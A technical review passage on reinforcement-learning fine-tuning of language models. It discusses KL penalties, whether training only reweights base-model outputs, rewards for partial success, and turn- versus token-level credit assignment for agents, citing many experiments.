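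Resetting the reference model several times has the same theoretical optimum as lowering β, so a theory that considers only the end point of training predicts that the two methods will work equally well. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to stand in for true preferences. With resets, the summaries of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a fixed reference model. No value of β with a fixed reference model matched the resets.

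Two of the other three models also gained 8 to 16 points, and the third lost half a point. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets had no consistent advantage over an ordinary penalty. Unlike Huang and colleagues, Ackermann and colleagues argue that the gains come from long training between resets, which leads to flatter regions of the objective where the reward model is more accurate. Their experiments don't rule out better coverage as a second cause. Under either explanation, two procedures with the same theoretical end point produced quite different models.

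### What limits drift without a fixed penalty

Several recent open recipes train without a KL penalty. *QwenGyre* (2026), a system for training agents on very long tasks, disables the penalty, and *GLM-5* (2026) leaves it out of the objective for agent training. Huang and colleagues note that the recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) also omits it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adjusts the penalty by subject and reports that a weak one, or none, can give better results in mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, drops the penalty because the policy and the reference model would not both fit in the memory of the two GPUs used for training.

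Other recipes change the reference during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for stability but periodically resets the reference and the optimiser, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate the loss and updates shrink. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar so that a model rewarded more for brief reasoning doesn't shorten its answers too fast. According to Huang and colleagues, Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 also reset the reference, through a loss that compares the new policy with the previous one. With each reset, the theoretical target moves further from the original base model.

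Whether a developer can safely drop the penalty depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, with rewards from either a rule that checked the answer or a small language model acting as judge. With the rule, test accuracy was 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it. With the judge, accuracy was 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the reward was sparse, but those models were trained from scratch, so they had no pretrained abilities to build on.

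The recipes without a penalty still limit each update. *GLM-5* ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* ignores below-average responses that the current policy has moved far away from. But these limits restrict the distance from a recent policy, not from the base model. If each batch can raise a probability by 20%, a hundred batches can raise it by a factor of about 80 million. *GLM-5* reports that skills deteriorated as one training stage followed another, and it adds a final stage in which the model learns to match the probabilities of its own earlier checkpoints, which is distribution matching with a fixed target.

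Learning from its own samples may also keep a policy close to its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor* (2025), compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting of the model's earlier abilities. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. They argue that, among the policies that solve the task, on-policy training favours those closest to the base model.

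With a verifier, that policy is the base model conditioned on success. In the four-response example, with a verifier that accepts AB and BB, it is 0.87 nats from the base model. A policy that always writes AB is 0.92 nats away, and one that always writes BB is 3.9 nats away. On-policy training can easily avoid always writing BB, because it rarely samples BB at first. But the policy that always writes AB has lost BB entirely, and it is only 0.05 nats further from the base model than the conditioned policy, which keeps BB. A small divergence is therefore good evidence that a model has kept most of its old behaviour, but not that it can still write its rare good responses.

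### Checking a particular run

A developer can test how close a run came to the tilted distribution by plotting log[π(y)/π₀(y)] against reward for several responses to one prompt. At the exact optimum, the points would lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. A straight line with a smaller slope would mean that the policy had moved in the predicted direction but stopped early. Wide scatter would mean that something other than the reward, such as sampling noise or shared parameters, had moved the probabilities.

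The results of the forecasting experiments look most like a line with too small a slope. For features that are already common in the model's samples, over a few hundred steps, the theory predicts the direction of change well but not its size. Under coverage collapse, rare, high-reward responses would instead fall far below the line. A plot of sampled responses could easily miss this, because the trained policy would almost never produce those responses. The developer would also have to score good responses from the base model.

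## Does training only reweight what the base model already produces?

A language model's softmax output layer gives every token a positive probability, so no response is strictly impossible, although the tilted distribution would keep any zero probability at zero. How much more likely a rare response can become depends on β. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and a verifier gives a reward of 1 for success. The optimal policy solves it about three times in a million at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.04. If the target is instead the base model conditioned on success, the optimal policy always solves it.

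In practice, a learner in the contextual bandit also has to try a response before it can learn that response's reward. If a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, only one response in ten billion is completely right, so a learner rewarded only at the end will almost certainly never see a success. The token-level MDP allows a reward after each step. The learner then needs about ten samples to find the first step and, once it has learned that, about ten more to find the second, or roughly 100 for all ten.

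Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At k = 256, a success rate of 0.27% is enough for an even chance. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens at random would solve every problem if k were astronomically large. It is therefore more useful to ask what the base model can produce within a realistic number of samples.

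### Base models catch up at large k

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained against a verifier. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

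Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. Both models had solved 25 of them. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24, and the trained model had at least one for 23.

They also argue that the base model could already write the trained model's responses. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had low perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) under the base model, similar to the base model's own most typical responses. But an average over tokens can hide the few choices that matter. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token response a probability of 1 in 1,000, that token raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%.

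The crossover looks like support for the Bayesian model, but the exact optimum predicts something else. With rewards of 0 and 1, the tilted distribution raises the success rate on every problem, so pass@k should rise at every k. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, makes this point and attributes the loss to small groups of samples. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no success 92% of the time. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the problem has no direct effect on the update. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the same network and can make the rare solution rarer still. (The coverage-collapse theorem shows that exact gradients can also cause such losses.)

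Zhou tested a remedy on Qwen2.5-7B. The program first draws eight responses to a problem from the base model. If none is correct, it replaces the GRPO update for that problem with a KL penalty towards the base model. The table gives the percentage of Omni-MATH problems solved, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 39.2 | 69.1 |
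| GRPO | 25.1 | 49.6 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with selective penalty | 29.0 | 58.0 | 73.0 |

The crossover here is no larger than the variation between runs. But GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points on a separate set of problems, which the base model solved less than 10% of the time but often solved at least once in 256 attempts. With the selective penalty, pass@256 rose by 2 points on these problems. Penalising every problem equally raised pass@256 to 70.3% in a single run by Zhou, but lowered pass@1 to 23.8%. Yue and colleagues found that a very weak penalty of this kind left pass@1 about the same and reduced pass@128.

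Solutions from outside the model can help more. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average across five models. When they added three rounds of teaching, each with about 20 worked solutions to problems at the edge of what the model could solve, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models.

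### Sharpening a base model without training

If training only concentrates probability on responses that the base model already makes likely, sampling differently from the base model might achieve the same result without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with the power distribution, which raises each response's base probability to a power α (they used 4) and renormalises. Their sampler approximates this distribution by picking a random position in a draft, having the model rewrite everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version by a rule that favours likely text. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

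Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make sampling less random, sharpens each next-token choice separately. The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, so it can favour an opening that leads to one very likely response over an opening that leads to many less likely ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (HumanEval). The GRPO model was trained only on mathematics.

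| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

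Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics for both Qwen models, without a verifier or any training. Low temperature alone accounted for well over half of power sampling's gain. The Phi results are less informative because GRPO barely improved that model on the task it was trained for.

Sharpening uses no information about reward, so it helps only when likely responses tend to be good. In the four-response example, α = 4 gives AA and AB a probability of 49% each, even though AA is worthless, and reduces BB from 2% to 0.0003%.

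This limit appears on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling gave no consistent improvement. The sampler also left more responses unfinished or stuck in repetition, so a better approximation of the power distribution might do somewhat better.

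They then had the base model write the responses, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Starting every response with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. When they kept that opening but used the base model's preferred token at the points of disagreement, they recovered only about half the gain, so the trained model's choices at those points mattered.

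This result fits the token-level MDP better than a simple sharpening account. Training changed a small share of the decisions, but each changed decision altered the text that the base model continued from, and the responses became almost twice as long. A small change in tokens can therefore produce a large change in whole responses.

### Building new procedures from old skills

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes ProRL (2025) as evidence that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), such gains are reportedly largest where the starting model is weak.

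*AuXSpec* also gives a recent example, in which a 27-billion-parameter model writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% before. The trained model passed that 85.7% within eight attempts. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved. The gap was narrowing at the largest numbers of attempts, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

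Experiments on combining skills help explain where gains like these come from. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a model that could already apply individual string functions. Reinforcement learning on problems that chain two functions taught it combinations it hadn't seen, including longer chains, while next-token training on the same data did not. Reinforcement learning on single functions wasn't enough either, as Yuan and colleagues note in a shorter account of the work.

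This condition may explain some negative results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

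The structure of a combination also affects how well models learn it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown generalised to problems with more numbers and to unfamiliar forms of expression. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided forms.

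Whether a combination of known methods counts as new depends partly on how "new" is defined. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen2.5 model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. When the model had learned both methods, reinforcement learning taught it to choose the right one for each puzzle, and its accuracy on harder puzzles reached at least 95%. When it had learned only one, accuracy levelled off at about 50% to 60%. The researchers saw no new methods emerge, and they note that in earlier work, models converged on a single strategy from their previous training.

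Abdulsalam and colleagues found a clearer case of reinforcement learning adding something new. They invented a grammar in which a symbol can expand into a string and the string can contract back into the symbol. They pretrained a small network from scratch on chains of single rewrites, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to one symbol. It received a reward of 1 for a well-formed chain that ended correctly. A limit of 256 tokens made the harder problems impossible to solve one rewrite at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it solved some within 16 attempts.

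The researchers knew the whole grammar, so they could check each step. The network trained with GRPO had learned valid shortcuts that combined several rewrites into one. Fine-tuning on successful responses alone also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. The reward did not depend on intermediate steps, so a successful response could include an invalid rewrite, and fine-tuning on that response trained the network to copy it. GRPO also used failed responses, in which invalid rewrites were more common.

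The result carried over to Qwen3-4B trained to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts per circuit, the trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, whereas the starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut on seven of the nine circuits that allowed it, although no training problem had required that shortcut.

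The reward was pass or fail, but the training problems varied in difficulty. By succeeding on easier problems, the network probably learned shortcuts that it could then use on problems it had never solved. A separate posterior for each prompt doesn't capture this, because success on one prompt leaves the prior for the others unchanged. But the shortcuts appeared reliably only when pretraining had included runs of consecutive contractions.

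Evidence from search agents is weaker. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gave a base model and a trained model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence. The base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, but failed on one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

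### Rewards for partial success

Clay and colleagues varied the starting probability and the reward directly. In their first task, a model had to produce a particular movie quote. They used four Qwen models, each in three versions: unmodified, fine-tuned to produce the quote more often, and fine-tuned to avoid it. The sparse reward was 1 if the response contained the quote and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for length. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the quote.

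| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Tuned towards quote, before | Tuned towards quote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 8.0 | 92.5 |

All the models tuned to avoid the quote stayed at a success rate of zero. Among the unmodified models, the one that started at 3.5% made little progress for about 40 steps, then learned the quote, while those that started at 0.5% or lower did not learn it reliably. Clay and colleagues call the 0.48% case a complete failure, but its success rate rose about twentyfold, so it may have needed only a longer run.

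They then replaced the sparse reward with a dense one that increased as the response got closer to the quote. They measured closeness by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the quote. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. The version that had already learned the quote well produced the exact quote less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because near misses were also rewarded.

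The second task was a single AIME problem, to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The sparse reward was given for the correct answer, 117. For the dense reward, a language model judge gave increasing credit for reaching each of five key steps. The table gives the percentage of 128 responses that had the correct answer.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
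|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Tuned towards the solution | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Tuned away from the solution | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Dense reward made a very large difference to the unmodified model. Some of its responses combined partial steps into valid solutions other than the one the researchers had used for fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that dense, accurate rewards can teach behaviours with negligible prior probability.

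The results support a slightly weaker conclusion, that partial credit can help a model learn a behaviour it would otherwise learn very slowly. They don't show that partial credit can create a behaviour the base model never produces in practice. A 3.9% success rate means about one success in 25 attempts, and a model with a 0.48% chance of producing the quote has a 71% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts, so both behaviours were already achievable by the pass@k standard. In the harder test, the model tuned away from the AIME solution never gave the right answer, even though its average dense reward rose to about 0.6.

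Sparse reward also has no universal threshold. A starting rate of 3.5% was enough for the quote, but 3.9% was not enough for the AIME problem. The dense AIME reward required someone who already knew the solution, and developers won't have such a person for an open problem.

### Why random rewards can raise scores

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards could improve the mathematical accuracy of Qwen models, though not of other model families. A reward that is independent of the response contains no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from the base model and the training process.

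Clay and colleagues propose that the effect of random rewards depends on the range of prompts. On a narrow set, the same likely responses recur and sometimes earn high rewards by chance, so the model becomes more certain of them. If those responses tend to be correct, accuracy rises. On a broad set, random rewards reinforce many different behaviours and make the model less certain overall.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts reproduced the gains, but training it on 10,000 varied conversations barely improved accuracy on MATH and lowered it on AMC, another set of competition problems. When a version of OLMo 3 was trained on a broad set, its scores for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions all collapsed after about 400 steps. When it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts instead, its general knowledge and instruction-following scores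 fell by only 2 or 3 points, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86% to about 32%.

The last result is hard to explain as sharpening. If a model answers 86% of problems correctly, becoming more certain of its usual answers should not make it get most problems wrong. With a baseline, random rewards give an expected update of zero, so any systematic narrowing must come from sampling noise or details of the algorithm. The narrow and broad sets also differ in size, subject and how often each prompt repeats, so the experiment can't isolate breadth as the cause.

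### How far the base model is a limit

The choice of k accounts for much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic results hold only on tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k. On Omni-MATH, Zhou's base model solved 69% of the problems within 256 attempts, so training had limited room to add new successes and could lose many rare solutions. On the hardest grammar problems, the base model had no successes, so training could not lose any.

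Longer training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, depending on whether the model keeps succeeding on harder ones. In single runs by Zhou, stopping at step 300 instead of step 1,000 gave the same pass@1 and a slightly higher pass@256 (70.2% instead of 68.4%). In the grammar experiment, by contrast, the shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 iterations. Partial credit, graded problems and a few worked solutions can each give the model something to learn from when a pass-or-fail reward on a hard problem would not.

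The base model therefore limits where training can start more than where it can end. Reweighting is a good approximation for short runs with a verifier on problems the base model sometimes solves, but a poor one for long runs in which learning one skill makes it possible to learn the next. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are also weak evidence that the much larger runs at leading developers face a ceiling.

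A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour shouldn't rely on its absence from the base model's samples. If the behaviour never appears in 1,024 samples, the 95% confidence interval for its probability still extends to about 0.3%. A smaller probability is only slightly more reassuring if each step of the behaviour earns a reward.

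## What changes when the model acts in an environment?

Coding agents, web agents and customer-service bots work over multiple turns. The model writes a message or a tool call, a program or a person answers, and the model continues from there. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes such a training loop. Software classifies each output as a reply to the user, a tool call or a decision to stop, then advances a simulated user and returns the next observation. A program scores the whole episode.

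Within a turn, the token-level MDP still applies, because software appends each token to the existing text. At the end of a turn, the next text depends on a search engine, a test suite or a user, and the training algorithm has no formula for the probabilities of that text.

### A process the model sees only in part

The standard formal model is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds two things to an MDP: a set of observations, and a rule O(o | s′, a) for the probability of observing o when action a leads to state s′. For a coding agent, the state s includes every file on the machine, the action a is one complete turn, and the observation o is whatever the terminal prints. The agent never sees s itself, only the history

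hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

so its policy has the form π(aₜ | hₜ). *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) uses this set-up, with an unknown rule for the next observation and a reward of 0 or 1 at the end.

A POMDP can be rewritten as an MDP whose states are histories. Let b(s | h) be the probability of the hidden state s given the history h, known as the belief. The next observation then has probability

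P(o | h, a) = Σ b(s | h) P(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a)

summed over s and s′. Even a deterministic environment looks random to an agent that doesn't know its state. The rewriting also assumes that the model's input contains the full history. Long episodes can outgrow the context window, and if software drops or summarises earlier turns, the model may lose facts it needs.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug that is equally likely to be in either of two files, and has time to edit only one. Running the tests shows which file is at fault. Any fixed sequence of actions succeeds half the time, while an agent that runs the tests and reacts to the output always succeeds. Running the tests earns no reward in itself and is valuable only for the information. When a model writes a single response instead, more tokens can help it work something out, but they can't reveal a fact that is missing from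 both the prompt and the network.

### The policy gradient still works

The log-probability of an episode τ, given its first observation, is

log p(τ) = Σ log P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) + Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Only the second sum depends on the network's parameters. REINFORCE can therefore weight every token the model generated by R(τ) − b, the episode's reward minus a baseline, without a description of how the environment works. The code must exclude tokens from the environment. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that including them in the probability ratios or the KL penalty would violate the derivation, because the policy didn't generate them.

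Episode-level and token-level credit still give the same expected update. That update averages over everything that might follow a token, which now includes the environment's replies as well as the model's own text. A single episode's reward is therefore a noisier measure of any one decision.

Hidden information can reduce that noise. Given the history, the model's choice is independent of anything it can't see, so a baseline may depend on the hidden state without biasing the update. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a Meta method called SWEET-RL that trains agents with a "privileged" critic of this kind. (A critic is a value network.)

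VinePPO samples fresh rollouts from partial episodes. This is harder when the model acts in an environment, because a program can't reset a conversation with a real customer to an earlier point.

### Conditioning on luck

The tilted distribution is a bigger problem. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a gamble with a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The base model picks each action half the time, and β = 1. The table gives the probability of each possible episode.

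| Episode | Base model | Base model conditioned on reward | Best policy with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.50 | 0.361 | 0.599 |
| Gamble, wins | 0.10 | 0.533 | 0.080 |
| Gamble, loses | 0.40 | 0.106 | 0.321 |

The middle column shows the distribution the Bayesian model prescribes, with each episode's probability multiplied by exp(reward) and renormalised. In it, 64% of episodes are gambles, and 83% of those win. Conditioning on reward has changed both how often the agent gambles and how often gambles win, but a real agent can control only how often it gambles. If it gambles 64% of the time, its mean reward is 0.74, below the base model's 0.80.

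KL-regularised control averages the reward over chance outcomes before exponentiating it. The gamble is worth 0.6 on average, so its weight is exp(0.6) = 1.82, against exp(1) = 2.72 for the safe action. The agent gambles 40% of the time and earns 0.84 on average. The two methods differ more when β is smaller. At β = 0.25, the conditioned distribution gambles 99.8% of the time and the optimal policy 17%.

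The equation behind DPO fails here too. For a single response, β log(π\*/π₀) equals R − V. In this example V is 0.82, so R − V is 2.18 when the gamble wins and −0.82 when it loses, but the log-ratio is −0.22 either way. The equation holds only on average, so a developer can't expect DPO on whole episodes to recover the optimal policy.

With pass-or-fail rewards, conditioning on success doesn't favour risky actions over reliable ones, but it still leaves the risky ones too much probability. Suppose the base model in the bug example runs the tests first half the time and otherwise edits a file blindly. Among its successful episodes, two thirds ran the tests and one third made a blind edit that happened to work. A model that copies this mixture still edits blindly a third of the time and fails on one task in six. As β shrinks, the penalised optimum for a single response with a deterministic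 verifier approaches the base model conditioned on success, but in the bug example it approaches a policy that always runs the tests.

The same problem arises with a single response when an erratic judge scores it, because the reward is also partly luck.

### Control as inference and its repair

This problem was familiar in control theory before anyone applied it to language models. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. It gives every step its own optimality variable, like the O of the Bayesian model, and conditions on all of them being true. With deterministic transitions, this exactly reproduces maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. With random transitions and a coefficient β, the value of an action becomes

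Q(h, a) = r + β log E[exp(V(h′) / β)]

where h′ is the history after the next observation. The ordinary soft value is

Q(h, a) = r + E[V(h′)]

The first formula gives the gamble a value of 1.57, and the second gives it 0.6. When β is large, the first value is higher by about Var(V) / (2β), which amounts to a bonus for risk. Levine explains that exact inference assumes the agent can influence the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones, and warns that the resulting policies can lead to disastrous outcomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

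Levine's repair is to hold the dynamics fixed and let only the policy vary, which restores the second formula. Statisticians call this structured variational inference, because it approximates the posterior using only distributions with a prescribed structure. In ordinary agent training, the repair takes no extra work. The environment's terms cancel when we compare two policies' episode distributions, p_π for the current policy and p₀ for the base model:

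log[p_π(τ) / p₀(τ)] = Σ log[π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ)]

A KL penalty on the model's own tokens, with episodes sampled from the real environment, is therefore the repaired objective.

Training with a KL penalty is still variational inference, but its optimum is no longer the posterior, because the posterior has the gamble winning 83% of the time and no policy can achieve that. The closest achievable distribution is 0.51 nats away. The direction of the divergence now matters even for a network of unlimited flexibility. Minimising KL(p_π ‖ posterior) gives a 40% chance of gambling, while minimising KL(posterior ‖ p_π) gives 64%. A model that imitates episodes weighted by exp(reward/β) learns the second policy.

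Holding the dynamics fixed doesn't give an agent a way to learn about them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises Levine's framework on the grounds that reinforcement learning means controlling an unknown system, and recommends a modified version, K-learning, that treats learning about the system as a statistical problem. For a language model agent, the objective with fixed dynamics measures how good a policy is, but doesn't identify which unfamiliar tools are worth trying.

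### Early experiments on turn-level credit

When a model acts in an environment, values can be assigned to turns as well as tokens. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trained two learners at once. A critic learned the value of each complete message from stored episodes, including some from older policies. A token-level policy learned to write messages, with the critic's advantage for the whole message as its reward at the end of the message.

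Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer on a version of Twenty Questions in which the agent had to identify one of 157 words and lost a point for every unsuccessful turn. With GPT-2 as the policy, ArCHer reached an average score of −17 in under 1,000 episodes, while token-level PPO needed more than 100,000. Part of that hundredfold gain came from reusing old episodes, which PPO discarded, rather than from working with turns. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the error bound for a token-level critic is γ√L times the bound for a message-level critic, where L is the maximum message length. For L = 64 tokens and γ = 0.95, that factor is 7.6, but it compares only worst cases.

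One of their baselines, which imitated the best 10% of recent episodes, improved quickly and then stalled. In the gambling example, the best 10% of the base model's episodes are exactly the winning gambles, so this method would teach the agent to gamble every time. Luck may not be why the baseline stalled in these experiments, but any method that selects episodes by outcome risks imitating choices that succeeded by luck.

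In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated the whole episode as one unit and compared GRPO with PPO, which had a token-level value network. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. PPO did better on a two-armed bandit and on Sokoban, while GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent sometimes slips. The researchers suggest that this randomness makes values hard to estimate, but the bandit is random too, so randomness can't be the whole explanation.

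Many of these runs collapsed into repeated stock phrases, a failure that Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap. The spread of rewards among episodes with the same starting point often fell before the collapse. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the half of prompts with the most varied rewards prevented that collapse.

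### Using states that repeat

In the token-level MDP, no state can be reached by two routes. Environments do have such states. An agent that opens the wrong product page and goes back sees the same search results as before, although its history is longer. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats to compare actions without a value network. Their algorithm, GiGPO, runs eight episodes of the same task, finds every environment state that came up more than once, and compares the discounted rewards that followed the different actions taken there. The advantage of an action is

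A = A(episode) + ω A(state)

where ω is a weight, set to 1 in their experiments. Suppose one agent opens the wrong item, returns to the results, opens the right one and succeeds, and another clicks through to the next page and fails. GRPO gives both clicks of the successful agent the same credit. GiGPO ranks the right item first, the wrong item second and the next page last. It needs a discount factor below 1 to separate the first two, because both clicks led to the same final reward. The discount, which has little use in single-response training, here does some of the credit assignment.

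Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with up to 50 steps, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GiGPO succeeded on 90.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and on 75.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains were 13.3 and 10.6 percentage points. GiGPO's extra computation took about half a second in a six-minute iteration.

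GiGPO depends on how often states recur, and if no state repeats, it reduces to GRPO. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this dependence as a limitation. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one visit. The comparison is also only approximate when the model's later choices depend on its history. For example, an agent that has already ruled out two products is in a better position than one seeing the same page for the first time.

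### Turn values and token values in 2026

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the main options and adds its own combination. It trains one value for each turn and one for each token. It takes the turn's advantage, then adds each token's deviation from the average token advantage in that turn. The table gives success rates in percent for a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on Sokoban and a 7-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments.

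| Method | Unit of credit | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Episode | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | Episode and repeated state | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| PPO, values linked across turns | Token | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | Turn | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | Turn and token | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Turn-level values account for most of the improvement here, and token-level detail adds 1 to 7 points. The results vary by task, though. On WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, token-level PPO reached 74.8%, close to VETTA's 76.0%.

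Further tests on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model suggest that how well the critic learns matters as much as the unit of credit. When the policy used only turn-level advantages, it succeeded 68.0% of the time with a critic trained only on turn values and 59.8% with one trained on both turn and token values. When it used only token-level advantages, it succeeded 44.8% of the time with a critic trained only on token values and 67.4% with one trained on both. Some of these differences may be noise, because Chen and colleagues measured variation between repeated evaluations of a trained model, not between training runs. They also varied the weight of the token-level term across benchmarks.

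The critic kept only the first two of the language model's 28 layers, which cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. The agents also did better than with a full-sized critic. If this holds for larger models, the memory needed for a value network is a weaker objection to using one for agents than it was for long reasoning.

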